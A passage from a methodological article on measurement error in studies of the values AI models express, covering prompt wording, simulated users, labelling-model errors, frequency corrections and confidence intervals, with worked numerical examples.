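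This difference may also explain conflicting findings about base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than the finished assistants. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which drew 200 answers to each scenario, found that base models' answers varied more. Both findings can be true if base models spread their probabilities widely across the possible answers and that spread changes little with the wording.

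### Simulated users

In a conversation of several turns, the wording of every message after the first depends on the messages before it. Suppose a simulated user mentions a job offer in another city. The tested model asks about her partner in one run and about the salary in the next, so the first conversation turns to family and the second to money. By the third turn, the model has a chance to stress loyalty in the first run and prudence in the second, so the two runs are now different tests even though they began as repeats of the same scenario.

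Results differ between such runs because both the tested model and the simulated user vary. Freezing a saved conversation before the last answer, as the previous section described, separates these two sources of variation, but it does not show what would happen with a different simulated user, who might reveal less, argue more or give up sooner.

Changing the simulated user can also shift the average. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed "professionalism" far more often when the user did. Suppose a model shows professionalism 69% of the time when the user brings it up and 20% of the time otherwise. If the simulated user brings it up in one conversation in ten, the model will show it about 25% of the time. With a simulated user who brings it up in three conversations in ten, the same model will show it about 35% of the time.

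There seems to be little published evidence on how much the frequency of a value changes when only the simulated user changes. The closest evidence comes from studies in which models play the participants in surveys or experiments. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) gave simulated participants the same information in instructions written in three ways. A score based on known patterns in human behaviour moved by up to 13.3 percentage points. Switching between four participant designs moved the score further in all four comparisons, by 3.2 to 24.4 points. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) also reports that simulated survey respondents vary systematically across prompts with the same meaning.

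In Tim's multi-turn check, as in a typical study, the simulated user had the same set-up in every conversation. The check used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a model called the auditor plays the other side of the conversation and can make up the scenario as it goes. The auditor received a description of two values to probe, and an automated grader scored the tested model on each value from 1 to 10. The full set of runs cost about $150. Four conversations per pair of values give a rough idea of the spread, but they cannot show whether another auditor would have found the same preferences.

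A researcher can test whether the choice of simulated user affects the results by running every tested model with at least two models in that role and reporting a frequency for each combination. If the tested models' frequencies all rise or fall together when the simulated user changes, their ranking may still be reliable even though the frequencies are not. If the ranking changes, the study has measured how particular pairs of models behave together. Giving each simulated user the same sheet of facts and goals helps keep the user's circumstances the same across conversations, so that only the manner differs.

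Writing the user's messages in advance would keep them identical in every run, which suits a study of how models respond to the same text. A study of what users encounter needs a user who reacts to the model's answers. Researchers should then count the effect of a model's early answers on the rest of the conversation as part of that model's behaviour.

### When a change of wording is error

Some people would object that sensitivity to wording is part of how a model behaves, not measurement error. If a model gives cautious advice to people who write formally and bold advice to people who write casually, an average over the two styles would hide a difference that users experience. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the quantity the study is meant to estimate.

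A study of one questionnaire necessarily keeps the wording fixed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), one such study, presents its Political Compass results as evidence about positions on that test, not about unconstrained political reasoning. This claim is sound but narrow, and readers will be tempted to generalize it.

If a study aims to estimate what users encounter, its wordings should match the way users write. The study should then report differences in results between writing styles as a finding. These differences also cause sampling error, because a study that tries three phrasings covers only a small part of what people type.

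A claim about a general disposition, such as "this model leans left", requires more evidence because it should hold under any change that leaves the question the same. Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims instead, which name the setting they apply to. Their own results provide good support for the local claim "GPT-3.5 falls in the left-libertarian quarter of this test under ten wordings", but not for a precise position on the chart.

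Whether forced choice is suitable also depends on the purpose of the measurement. If a model will have to rank patients for treatment and cannot abstain, its choices without a neutral option are relevant. Those choices are weak evidence that it would favour some patients in a conversation where it could decline to choose.

The order of the options is different, because researchers rarely want to measure how cautious a model is under one particular order. They should use each order equally often, but they should also look at the results for each order separately. A model that always picks the first of two options will score 50% when the orders are balanced, even though its answers have nothing to do with the question. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) similarly argues that inconsistent answers raise doubts about whether a model understands the question, and that using more prompts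 does not remove those doubts.

Stability under rewording also does not show that a test predicts behaviour. Jung and colleagues compared models' sexism scores with the wording the models used in reference letters for men and women, and their racism scores with the neighbourhoods they recommended to black and white users. Both correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced test scores tended to behave in a more biased way. Varying the task matters more than refining the questionnaire when a study is about what a model does with real requests.

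### Treating wording as a sample

Once researchers have defined what they want to estimate, they can treat the wordings they use as a sample of those they might have used, just as they do with scenarios. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) sets out a statistical model for this, in which alternative wordings must have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. "What is your view?" and "What is your opinion?" would qualify as two wordings of one question, but multiple-choice and free-text versions need separate results because their answer formats differ.

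*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a looser rule than Messing's, treating a plain prompt and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning as samples from the same range of prompting strategies. Messing's rule is safer for measuring values, because asking for an explanation can change the results. When Khan and colleagues asked models to explain themselves before rating job applicants' letters, the ratings shifted significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

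*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which concerns the labelling of texts, recommends at least three paraphrases. More are better, because three values give only a crude estimate of how much results vary with wording. Researchers should check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. Moore and colleagues used a model to write their paraphrases, then read 657 cases on controversial topics and removed three whose meaning had changed. Paraphrases from one model may still be more alike than real users' phrasings, which would make the variation look too small.

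A wording that ought to change the answers is also a useful check. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between several versions of an instruction to answer consistently. When the models were then told to be inconsistent, their agreement with the human answers fell below chance. Without that check, the small differences might have meant that the instruction had no effect.

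If every scenario opens with the same sentence, a quirk of that sentence can push all the answers the same way, and adding scenarios will not reduce the error. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignore this kind of error become less reliable as the number of test items grows. Using several openings reduces the error. If each scenario has its own separately written wordings, their quirks are more likely to cancel out across scenarios.

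A study should run each wording the same number of times, so that the spread between wordings can be compared with the spread between repeats of the same wording. The table shows an invented study that puts the same scenarios to a model in five wordings, runs each wording three times and records how often the model recommends caution.

| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
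| A | 21% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| B | 24% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% |
| D | 31% | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| E | 36% | 34% | 35% | 35% |

Repeats of one wording have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, while the averages for the five wordings have a standard deviation of 5.1 points. A researcher who used only wording A would report 22%, with a standard error of 0.6 points from the repeats. The average over all five wordings is 28%, with a standard error of 5.1/√5, or 2.3 points, from the choice of wordings. A hundred more runs of wording A would not bring its result closer to 28%. The study should report the average, both standard deviations and the figure for each wording.

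The spread over wordings may be small. Messing put multiple-choice knowledge questions to models in four wordings, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Those questions have correct answers, however, and Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on topics where people disagree. A pilot with a few wordings and a few repeats of each will show whether answers vary more between wordings or between repeats for the values and models being studied.

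## Errors in labelling and grouping the values

To measure how often a model expresses a value, researchers use a labelling model to mark the values in saved conversations. The labelling model may mark different values when it reads the same conversation again, or it may make the same mistake every time. Rerunning it on the same conversations reveals inconsistency, but not mistakes that it makes every time. Researchers can find those only by comparing the labels with an outside standard, such as careful human labels.

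### Labels that change on a rerun

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured how much a model's judgements vary when it judges the same answers repeatedly. The study used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges which of two other models answered a prompt better. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts in three identical runs at temperature zero. The total scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs.

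The totals stayed close because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The closest results changed most often. On a rerun, 43.4% of tied prompts had a different outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the widest margins. Similarly, a value label probably stays the same when a reply clearly advises caution and changes when it only adds a mild warning.

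Such changes usually have little effect on the estimated frequency of a value. Suppose 10% of the labels for caution change between two labelling runs on the same 1,000 conversations. As with the Reddit dilemmas, half of that share, 0.05, is the average variance within a conversation. This variance contributes a standard error of √(0.05/1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A study that labels each conversation once does not need to add this to its interval, because the ordinary standard error already includes all the variation in the labels. Inconsistent labels matter more when researchers rely on individual labels, for example to pick out conversations to read or to study which values occur together.

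A measured frequency can be wrong even when repeated runs change about as many labels in one direction as in the other. Suppose a value is present in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and the labelling model gets each conversation wrong with a probability of 5%, at random. It will mark the value as present in about 95 of the 100 and about 45 of the other 900, giving a frequency of 14% instead of 10%. On a second run, almost one label in ten will change, about half in each direction, and the frequency will again be close to 14%. The figure is too high because the value is absent from nine times as many conversations as it is present in, so the model wrongly marks it as present more often than it misses it.

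If the errors are random, labelling each conversation three times and taking the majority label reduces them. In this example, it cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and the measured frequency to 10.6%. It does not correct errors that all three labels share.

Researchers can also make labels more repeatable by changing the prompt, but this may change the result. When Yorke used a shorter prompt that asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the total score fell by about four points. We cannot tell from the greater consistency which prompt gave better verdicts.

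### Errors that repeat

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied methods that exam researchers developed for human markers to models that grade essays. Twelve models graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. Some models were much harsher than others. On the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian school exam, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays.

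The usual check, correlation with human scores, barely detected this difference. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant gap between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation. One grading, or the average of two, was enough to make a model's scores highly repeatable, but repetition did not make the models as accurate as a second trained human marker on most sets of essays. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that do not document their markers, so it is hard to say which model was closest to the right standard, but the 219-point gap between models does not depend on those scores.

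A labelling model's bias can also change with its version. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from one company, the harshness of essay grading shifted, in one case by 133 points. Regrading the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest required about 100. In a value study, relabelling old conversations can detect such shifts.

The studies by Yorke and Sunkavalli covered Arena-Hard's coding and mathematics problems and the quality of essays, not values. But Huang and colleagues found a repeated error in their own study of values. They used one of their prompts to classify how Claude responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. Human reviewers noticed that the label was often "strong support" when the user had asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post. The task was to write persuasively, so the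 label was weak evidence of whether Claude endorsed the view. A sample with more of these requests would make the model appear more supportive.

Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of an essay influences every sub-score. Grading each aspect in a separate request halved the effect. In a value study, a generally warm reply might lead the labelling model to mark "warmth", "encouragement" and "positivity" together, even if only one is clearly present. Anthropic built its four axes from values that tend to occur together, so if the model judged many values in one request, a halo effect could have made the axes look stronger than they are. Relabelling a few hundred conversations with one value per request would test this.

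### How far people agree about values

Human labels are the natural standard for checking a labelling model, but people often disagree about values too. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values to mark passages in news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The annotators used a psychological theory that distinguishes ten basic values, or 19 in a finer version. They trained with a shared guide and practice sentences, and the organisers discussed difficult cases every week.

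The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. It was 0.546 for the ten values and 0.486 for the 19, both below the commonly cited threshold of 0.667. Agreement on whether a value is present at all may be even lower, because the calculation covers only passages where two annotators' selections overlapped by at least half. It leaves out cases where one person marked a value and the other marked nothing.

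Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, provide evidence from model replies, which are closer to the subject than political texts. They put models in situations where two values conflict and had GPT-4o rate on a six-point scale how well each reply fitted a given value. Three students independently rated 150 of the replies. The average correlation was 0.748 between GPT-4o's ratings and the students', and 0.760 among the students' own ratings.

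By this measure, GPT-4o's ratings were about as close to a typical student's as another student's would be. But the correlations do not rule out a constant bias, such as rating every reply a point too high on security. A second labelling model, Qwen3.6-plus, agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the students did, with a correlation of 0.804. The two models may share tendencies that people lack, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement with a person.

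A study has to define what counts as a correct label. A workable definition is the label several trained people would agree on after discussing the conversation. If researchers treat one person's labels as the truth, that person's mistakes will count as errors by the labelling model.

### Anthropic's checks on its labels

Huang and colleagues report that the labels for Claude's values matched human judgement in 98.8% of cases, which is 79 of the 80 conversations reviewed. The six reviewers had to think of the values they would have chosen, check that the machine's labels covered them, and check that its reasoning did not read too much or too little into the conversation.

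The reviewers judged labels that the labelling model had already produced, and people tend to accept a plausible answer when they see one. A stricter test would have reviewers write their own labels before seeing the model's. Good coverage is also an easier standard to meet than an exact match. Agreement fell to 90.0% when the model had to choose a single category for Claude's response to the user's values.

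Each verdict covers a whole conversation, which has four value labels on average, so we cannot work out from the 98.8% how often the model misses a value such as honesty or marks it by mistake. We can infer even less about rare values. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occur in less than 0.04% of conversations, so a random set of 80 conversations would probably contain no example of any particular one of these.

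Privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations in the study, so Huang and colleagues used conversations that users had submitted as feedback. These may not be typical, because people are more likely to send feedback when an answer is unusually good or bad. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. This limitation is important because the experts in *ValuesML* often disagreed.

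The sample of 80 conversations also leaves a wide margin of error. Huang and colleagues report it as ±3.3 percentage points, which would put the upper limit above 100%. A Wilson interval, explained in the next section, runs from about 93.3% to 99.8%, so the labels could be wrong in about one conversation in 15 even if the reviewers' judgements were perfect.

Some disagreements came from an unclear rule. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the text expresses religious devotion, but it is debatable whether the labelling model should attribute that value to Claude. The researchers have to choose a rule and put it in the prompt, because more accurate labelling would not settle the question.

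The main risk in the 2026 study was that the labelling model would apply labels differently across languages. If it applied the label "warmth" more readily in Hindi than in Russian, the results would show a difference between the languages even if Claude's replies were equally warm. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The news report doesn't give a figure for how often the labels matched across translations.

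A translation test suits this problem well because the content stays almost the same while the language changes. But a translator may make a text warmer or more formal, so some differences in the labels may be correct. A labelling model that misses honesty in every language will also pass, because the test only compares the languages with one another. The test used eight languages, fewer than half of the 20 that the study compared.

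Anthropic also defends its labels by noting that the results match the models' reputations. For example, users had said that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and the study found that it leans towards caution. This match makes it less likely that the labels are mostly noise, but The Decoder notes that it is not an independent check, because the profiles largely agree with Anthropic's own descriptions of its models.

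### Correcting a frequency

Researchers can correct a value's measured frequency for labelling errors if they know the labelling model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of truly present values that the model labels as present. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of truly absent values that it leaves unlabelled.

If the true frequency is *p*, the value is present in a share *p* of conversations, and the model marks *p* × *Se* of the total correctly. The value is absent in the remaining share, 1 − *p*, and the model marks a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those by mistake. The observed frequency *q* is the sum:

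*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, a true frequency of 10% gives an observed frequency of 13% (8.5% true positives plus 4.5% false positives). The table shows the observed frequency for several true frequencies, with the same sensitivity and two levels of specificity.

| True frequency | Observed, specificity 0.95 | Observed, specificity 0.99 |
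|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 17.8% |
| 40% | 37.0% | 34.6% |

Labelling errors make rare values look too common and common values look too rare. They also shrink the differences between frequencies, multiplying each by *Se* + *Sp* − 1. With a sensitivity (*Se*) of 0.85 and a specificity (*Sp*) of 0.95, this factor is 0.80, so the 10-point gap between true frequencies of 10% and 20% appears as 8 points.

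Even a specificity of 0.99 is too low for rare values. If a value is present in one conversation out of 1,000, it will be labelled as present in about 11, and ten of those labels will be wrong. A value that never occurs would still be labelled as present in 1% of conversations.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the corrected frequency:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

If the sensitivity is 0.85 and the specificity is 0.95, an observed frequency of 13% becomes (0.13 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an observed 3% becomes −2.5%, which is impossible. The specificity in the study's conversations must then be higher than the researchers assumed, unless the negative result is due to chance.

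The two rates differ from value to value. A labelling model may easily recognise an apology but miss humility, so the correction can't rely on a single overall accuracy figure. A study with hundreds of values can't measure the rates for all of them, but it can for the few its main claims depend on. If the rates also differ between tested models, each model needs its own correction, which the section on comparing two models covers.

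### The uncertainty of the correction

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels, and a corrected interval has to include their uncertainty. For large samples, the variance of the corrected frequency is approximately

[Var(*q*) + *p*² × Var(*Se*) + (1 − *p*)² × Var(*Sp*)] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance of the observed frequency, and the other two come from the error rates. Because these two are weighted by *p*² and (1 − *p*)², specificity matters far more than sensitivity when a value is rare.

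Suppose a labelling model marks caution in 13% of 10,000 conversations. People label a separate random sample of 400 conversations from the same source and find caution in 40. The labelling model marks 34 of those 40, so its sensitivity is 0.85, and 18 of the other 360, so its specificity is 0.95.

The three terms in the brackets are about 0.000011, 0.000032 and 0.000107. Dividing their sum by 0.80² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%. Without the correction, the interval would be 12.3% to 13.7%, which does not contain the corrected estimate of 10%. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. More human labels would reduce the standard error much more than labelling a million conversations by machine instead of 10,000, which would lower it only from 1.53 to 1.47 points.

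The formula assumes that the error rates also hold for the conversations in the study. They may not if the human labels come from different conversations, such as ones where users gave feedback, ones in another language or ones from an earlier month. If the true specificity is 0.93 and the researchers use 0.95, a true frequency of 10% will come out as about 12% after correction, and no term in the formula accounts for this error.

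### Prediction-powered inference

If people can label a random sample of the study's own conversations, prediction-powered inference is a better way to use their labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to combine a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels. It takes the machine-labelled frequency of a value in the large set and adds the average of the human label minus the machine label in the small set.

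In the caution example, the labelling model marked 52 of the 400 conversations in the human-labelled sample (13%), and people marked 40 (10%). The model's rate was 3 percentage points higher, so we subtract 3 points from its rate in the large set, which was also 13%, to get an estimate of 10%. If the model had marked 14% of the large set, the estimate would have been 11%.

The method works whatever errors the labelling model makes, and researchers do not need to know the model's sensitivity or specificity. If the machine labels are poor, the differences between human and machine labels in the small sample vary more, and the interval becomes wider. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the machine labels divided by the number of conversations in the large set, plus the variance of the human-machine differences divided by the number in the small set. A later refinement gives the machine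 labels less weight when they are less informative.

The table compares the methods on the caution example.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 13% | 0.3 points | 12.3% to 13.7% |
| 400 human labels alone | 10% | 1.5 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% | 1.5 points | 7.0% to 13.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 1.3 points | 7.5% to 12.5% |
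| The same, with weighted machine labels | 10% | 1.1 points | 7.9% to 12.1% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does no better here than using the 400 human labels alone, because it uses the human sample only to estimate the error rates and not for the 10% of that sample that expressed caution. Weighted prediction-powered inference combines the 400 human labels with the 10,000 machine labels and gives about the same precision as 780 human labels would alone.

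Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled conversations to be a random sample of the ones the study describes. Huang and colleagues could not meet this condition because no person was allowed to read their sample. They could instead have used a Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates from the feedback conversations, if they were willing to assume that those rates also applied to their sample. In a simulation, people can read a random sample of the conversations, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

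Rare values are difficult to measure under either method. A random sample of 400 conversations will probably contain no case of a value with a frequency of 0.1%. People can read all the conversations that the machine marked and count how many of the marks are right. They still need to look for missed cases among the unmarked conversations, and finding none in 1,000 is consistent with a missed-case rate of up to about 0.3%, three times the frequency they are trying to measure.

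### Free text or a fixed list

The free-text labels of the 2025 study and the fixed list of the 2026 study lead to different errors.

When the labelling model writes free-text labels, it lists the few values that stand out most. Claude tries to help in almost every conversation, but only 23.4% of conversations are labelled "helpfulness", probably because the model often chose a more specific label. The figure therefore measures how often helpfulness was prominent enough to mention. If the model had to mark helpfulness as present or absent in each conversation, it would probably mark it present far more often.

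The instructions also affect which values the model reports. For the conversation about shorter product titles, the main prompt produced four labels. Huang and colleagues also ran a version that asked only for values the assistant explicitly stated and told the model to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism. It returned "none" for the same conversation.

Free-text labelling has an advantage for rare values, because the model seldom writes an unusual label unless something in the conversation prompts it. If a label appears in 0.04% of conversations, at most 0.04% of conversations can be falsely marked with it, so its specificity is at least about 99.96%. Its weakness is sensitivity, since the model may leave out a value that is present but not prominent.

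A fixed list makes the labelling model consider every value, which should reduce the number it misses. It also creates 339 chances per conversation to mark a value by mistake. With a specificity of 99% for each value, the model would add more than three false values to an average conversation. The average number of labels in the 2025 study was only 4.0. With a specificity of 99.9%, the model would add about one false value every three conversations.

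Researchers can check whether a model marks values that are absent, with little extra work, by adding decoy values that should almost never apply to the conversations being labelled. If the model marks "sportsmanship" in 2% of conversations about tax returns, researchers have little reason to trust its marks for other rare values. This check is only rough, because the model may make more mistakes with values that are closer to the subject.

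Fixed lists also omit values that their compilers did not think of. It makes sense to use free text first to discover which values occur, and then a fixed list to compare their frequencies, as Anthropic did over its two studies. Labelling the same sample of conversations in both formats would show how much of a change in frequency comes from the format.

### How grouping changes a frequency

When a labelling model generates its own labels, it may give one value several different labels. Among the values that users expressed in the 2025 study, "clarity" appears in 2.2% of conversations and "clear communication" in 1.4%. If the two labels mean the same thing, splitting them makes the value look rarer than it is.

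If "clarity" appears in 2.2% of conversations and "clear communication" in 1.4%, a value that merges them could appear in anywhere from 2.2% to 3.6%. The lower figure applies if every conversation with "clear communication" also has "clarity", and the higher one if the labels never occur together. A study should therefore keep the labels for each conversation, or at least count how often the merged ones overlap, so that the exact figure can be calculated.

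Merging values can also change their ranking. "Analytical rigor" (5.5%) and "accuracy" (5.3%) are ninth and tenth among Claude's values. Combined, they would appear in between 5.5% and 10.8% of conversations, depending on how often they occur together, and would rank sixth if that figure were above 6.6%. Whether one value ranks above another may therefore depend on how finely someone divided each of them.

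Splitting one value across many labels can make it disappear, because Anthropic's privacy software drops the rarest labels. If the labelling model gives a value 50 different labels, each in two conversations, the software may delete all 100 cases before anyone can group them.

Errors accumulate when researchers label individual values first and merge them into groups afterwards. Suppose a group contains ten values and the labelling model wrongly marks each of them in 1% of conversations. If the mistakes are independent, about 10% of conversations will have at least one false mark and so count towards the group. The 2026 study avoided this problem by merging the values before labelling, so the model made a single decision about each merged value.

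### Testing whether the groups are stable

The hierarchy in the 2025 study came from an algorithm with random steps. The software first turned each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorted the labels into neighbourhoods with k-means clustering, which usually starts from randomly chosen centres and can produce different groups when those centres change. A language model then proposed higher-level groups and removed duplicates. When the model assigned each value to a group, the software randomised the process so that the order of the options would not favour any of them. The researchers set the number of top-level groups to five, so that number is not a finding about Claude.

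A single label can noticeably change the top-level results. "Transparency" appears in 17.4% of conversations and accounts for more than 4% of all value mentions. Epistemic values make up 22.2% of mentions and social values 21.4%. If another run of the algorithm moved a label as common as "transparency" from one group to the other, it could reverse their order even if the conversations and labels stayed the same.

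Researchers can test for this without labelling anything again:

1. Save the labels for every conversation and run the whole grouping procedure about 20 times, with a new random seed each time and no editing by hand.
2. Compare the groupings in pairs. The adjusted Rand index is a standard measure based on which values two groupings put together. It is 1 for identical groupings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
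3. Choose a few important values, such as honesty, and find the group that contains each one in every run. Group names are a poor guide, because the language model may name the same group differently each time.
4. Recalculate the frequency of that group in each run and report the range.

The last step matters most for a published frequency. Two groupings can have a high Rand index because they agree on thousands of rare values, yet differ on the one common label that determines a group's frequency. If the group containing honesty ranges from 18% to 31% of conversations across the 20 runs, a sampling interval of ±0.2 percentage points greatly understates the uncertainty.

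Rerunning the analysis with new seeds tests only the random steps. Researchers can also vary the number of groups and the software that represents the meanings. Merging by hand, as Anthropic did for its list of 339, involves no random seed, but another person might merge differently. To check this, two people can group the same labels independently, and researchers can calculate the main frequencies under both versions.

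A study can also avoid the problem by defining its groups before counting. If the researchers publish the exact list of labels that belong to "honesty", the frequency refers to that list, and anyone with the labels can recalculate it. Readers who think another label belongs on the list can see how much adding it would change the frequency.

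## Putting a confidence interval on one frequency

For a frequency *p* measured in *n* independent conversations, the simple standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. This formula produced the interval of 23.4% ± 0.15 points for "helpfulness" in the first section.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations approximately follows this curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends such intervals for tests with many independent questions.

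### What ±0.15 points covers

The interval accounts only for random variation in which conversations were sampled. It doesn't account for the choice of week, errors by the labelling model or the list of values, because the formula has no terms for them. If the labelling model had assigned "helpfulness" at random but at the same rate, the interval would be just as narrow.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited population of possible questions. This assumption suits claims about more than the conversations that took place. A researcher who only wants to know the frequency in that week's traffic can multiply the standard error by √(1 − *n*/*N*), where *N* is the number of subjective conversations in the week. If the sample contains a tenth of them, the interval becomes about 5% narrower.

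### Small samples and extreme frequencies

The simple formula is unreliable when a sample is small or a frequency is close to 0% or 100%. Huang and colleagues had reviewers check the value labels for 80 conversations, and 79 passed. The formula gives a standard error of 1.24 points and an interval from 96.3% to 101.2%, although the pass rate cannot exceed 100%. If all 80 had passed, the standard error would have been zero, implying complete certainty.

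*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from tests with 15 and 20 questions. In any sample of at least 14 conversations, the interval extends below 0% if the value is present in only one to three of them, and above 100% if it is absent from only one to three.

Even intervals with sensible limits can be too narrow, because the formula calculates the standard error from the measured frequency. A sample that by chance contains too few cases of a value gives a frequency that is too low and a standard error that is too small. If a value's true frequency is 2% and a researcher draws 100 conversations, about 13% of such samples contain no cases and give an interval from 0% to 0%. Only about 87% of the supposed 95% intervals contain the true 2%.

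### The Wilson interval

The statistician E. B. Wilson published a better method in 1927. It considers every possible true frequency π and keeps those for which the measured frequency would be an unsurprising result. A result counts as unsurprising if it lies within 1.96 standard errors of π, with the standard error calculated from π and not from the measured frequency:

(*p* − π)² ≤ *z*² × π(1 − π)/*n*, where *z* = 1.96

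Solving this quadratic inequality for π gives an interval with

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z*/(1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 79 of 80, the centre is 96.5% and the half-width is 3.3 points, so the interval runs from about 93.3% to 99.8%. The centre is closer to 50% than the measured 98.75%, and is about what the researchers would have measured with two more conversations that passed and two more that failed. In the example with a true frequency of 2% and 100 conversations, 94.9% of Wilson intervals contain the true value.

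Huang and colleagues published a range of 98.8% ± 3.3%, which extends past 100% because they put the Wilson half-width around the measured frequency instead of around the Wilson interval's centre, 96.5%. The other margins in the same appendix also match Wilson half-widths, but the mistake is harder to notice there. For example, the labels for how Claude responded to users' values matched human judgement in 90.0% ± 6.7% of cases, which looks like 83.3% to 96.7%, while the Wilson interval is 81.5% to 94.8%. Studies can avoid this problem by printing both limits.

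### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, replaces the normal curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. For 79 of 80, its lower limit is the true frequency at which 79 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit is the true frequency at which 79 or fewer would have that probability. If the conversations are independent, the method guarantees coverage of at least 95%. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually higher than that, and the interval is wider than necessary.

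A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each frequency is before the data are seen. The most common prior treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *k* cases in *n* conversations, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Given the prior, the true frequency has a 95% probability of being inside this particular interval, whereas the 95% of a confidence interval is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true frequency over many repetitions.

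| Method | 2 of 20 | 79 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −3.1% to 23.1% | 96.3% to 101.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% | 93.3% to 99.8% | 0% to 4.6% |
| Exact | 1.2% to 31.7% | 93.2% to 100.0% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.0% to 30.4% | 93.3% to 99.7% | 0.0% to 4.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true frequencies. They drew 100 true frequencies at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 data sets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. With 100 observations, the simple 95% intervals contained the true frequency only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller samples. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

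The simulation slightly favoured the Bayesian method, because the true frequencies came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the frequencies from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem lessened as the samples grew. The simulation also makes the simple formula look better than it would in value studies, because most of the simulated frequencies were well away from 0% and 100%, while most of the values found in Claude's conversations are very rare.

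Although their recommendations differ, Miller and Bowyer et al. both accept the simple formula for thousands of independent observations. Bowyer et al. decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the data. They also point out that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse in large samples. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates Wilson and exact intervals in one line of code, so there is little reason to use the simple formula for a single frequency, except for quick mental arithmetic.

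### Rare values

Even in a large sample, the simple formula is unreliable if the value is rare enough, because precision depends on the number of cases found. Huang and colleagues report a few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which occurred in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of 308,210, that is about 31 conversations. The Wilson interval runs from roughly 0.007% to 0.014%, so the upper limit is about twice the lower one.

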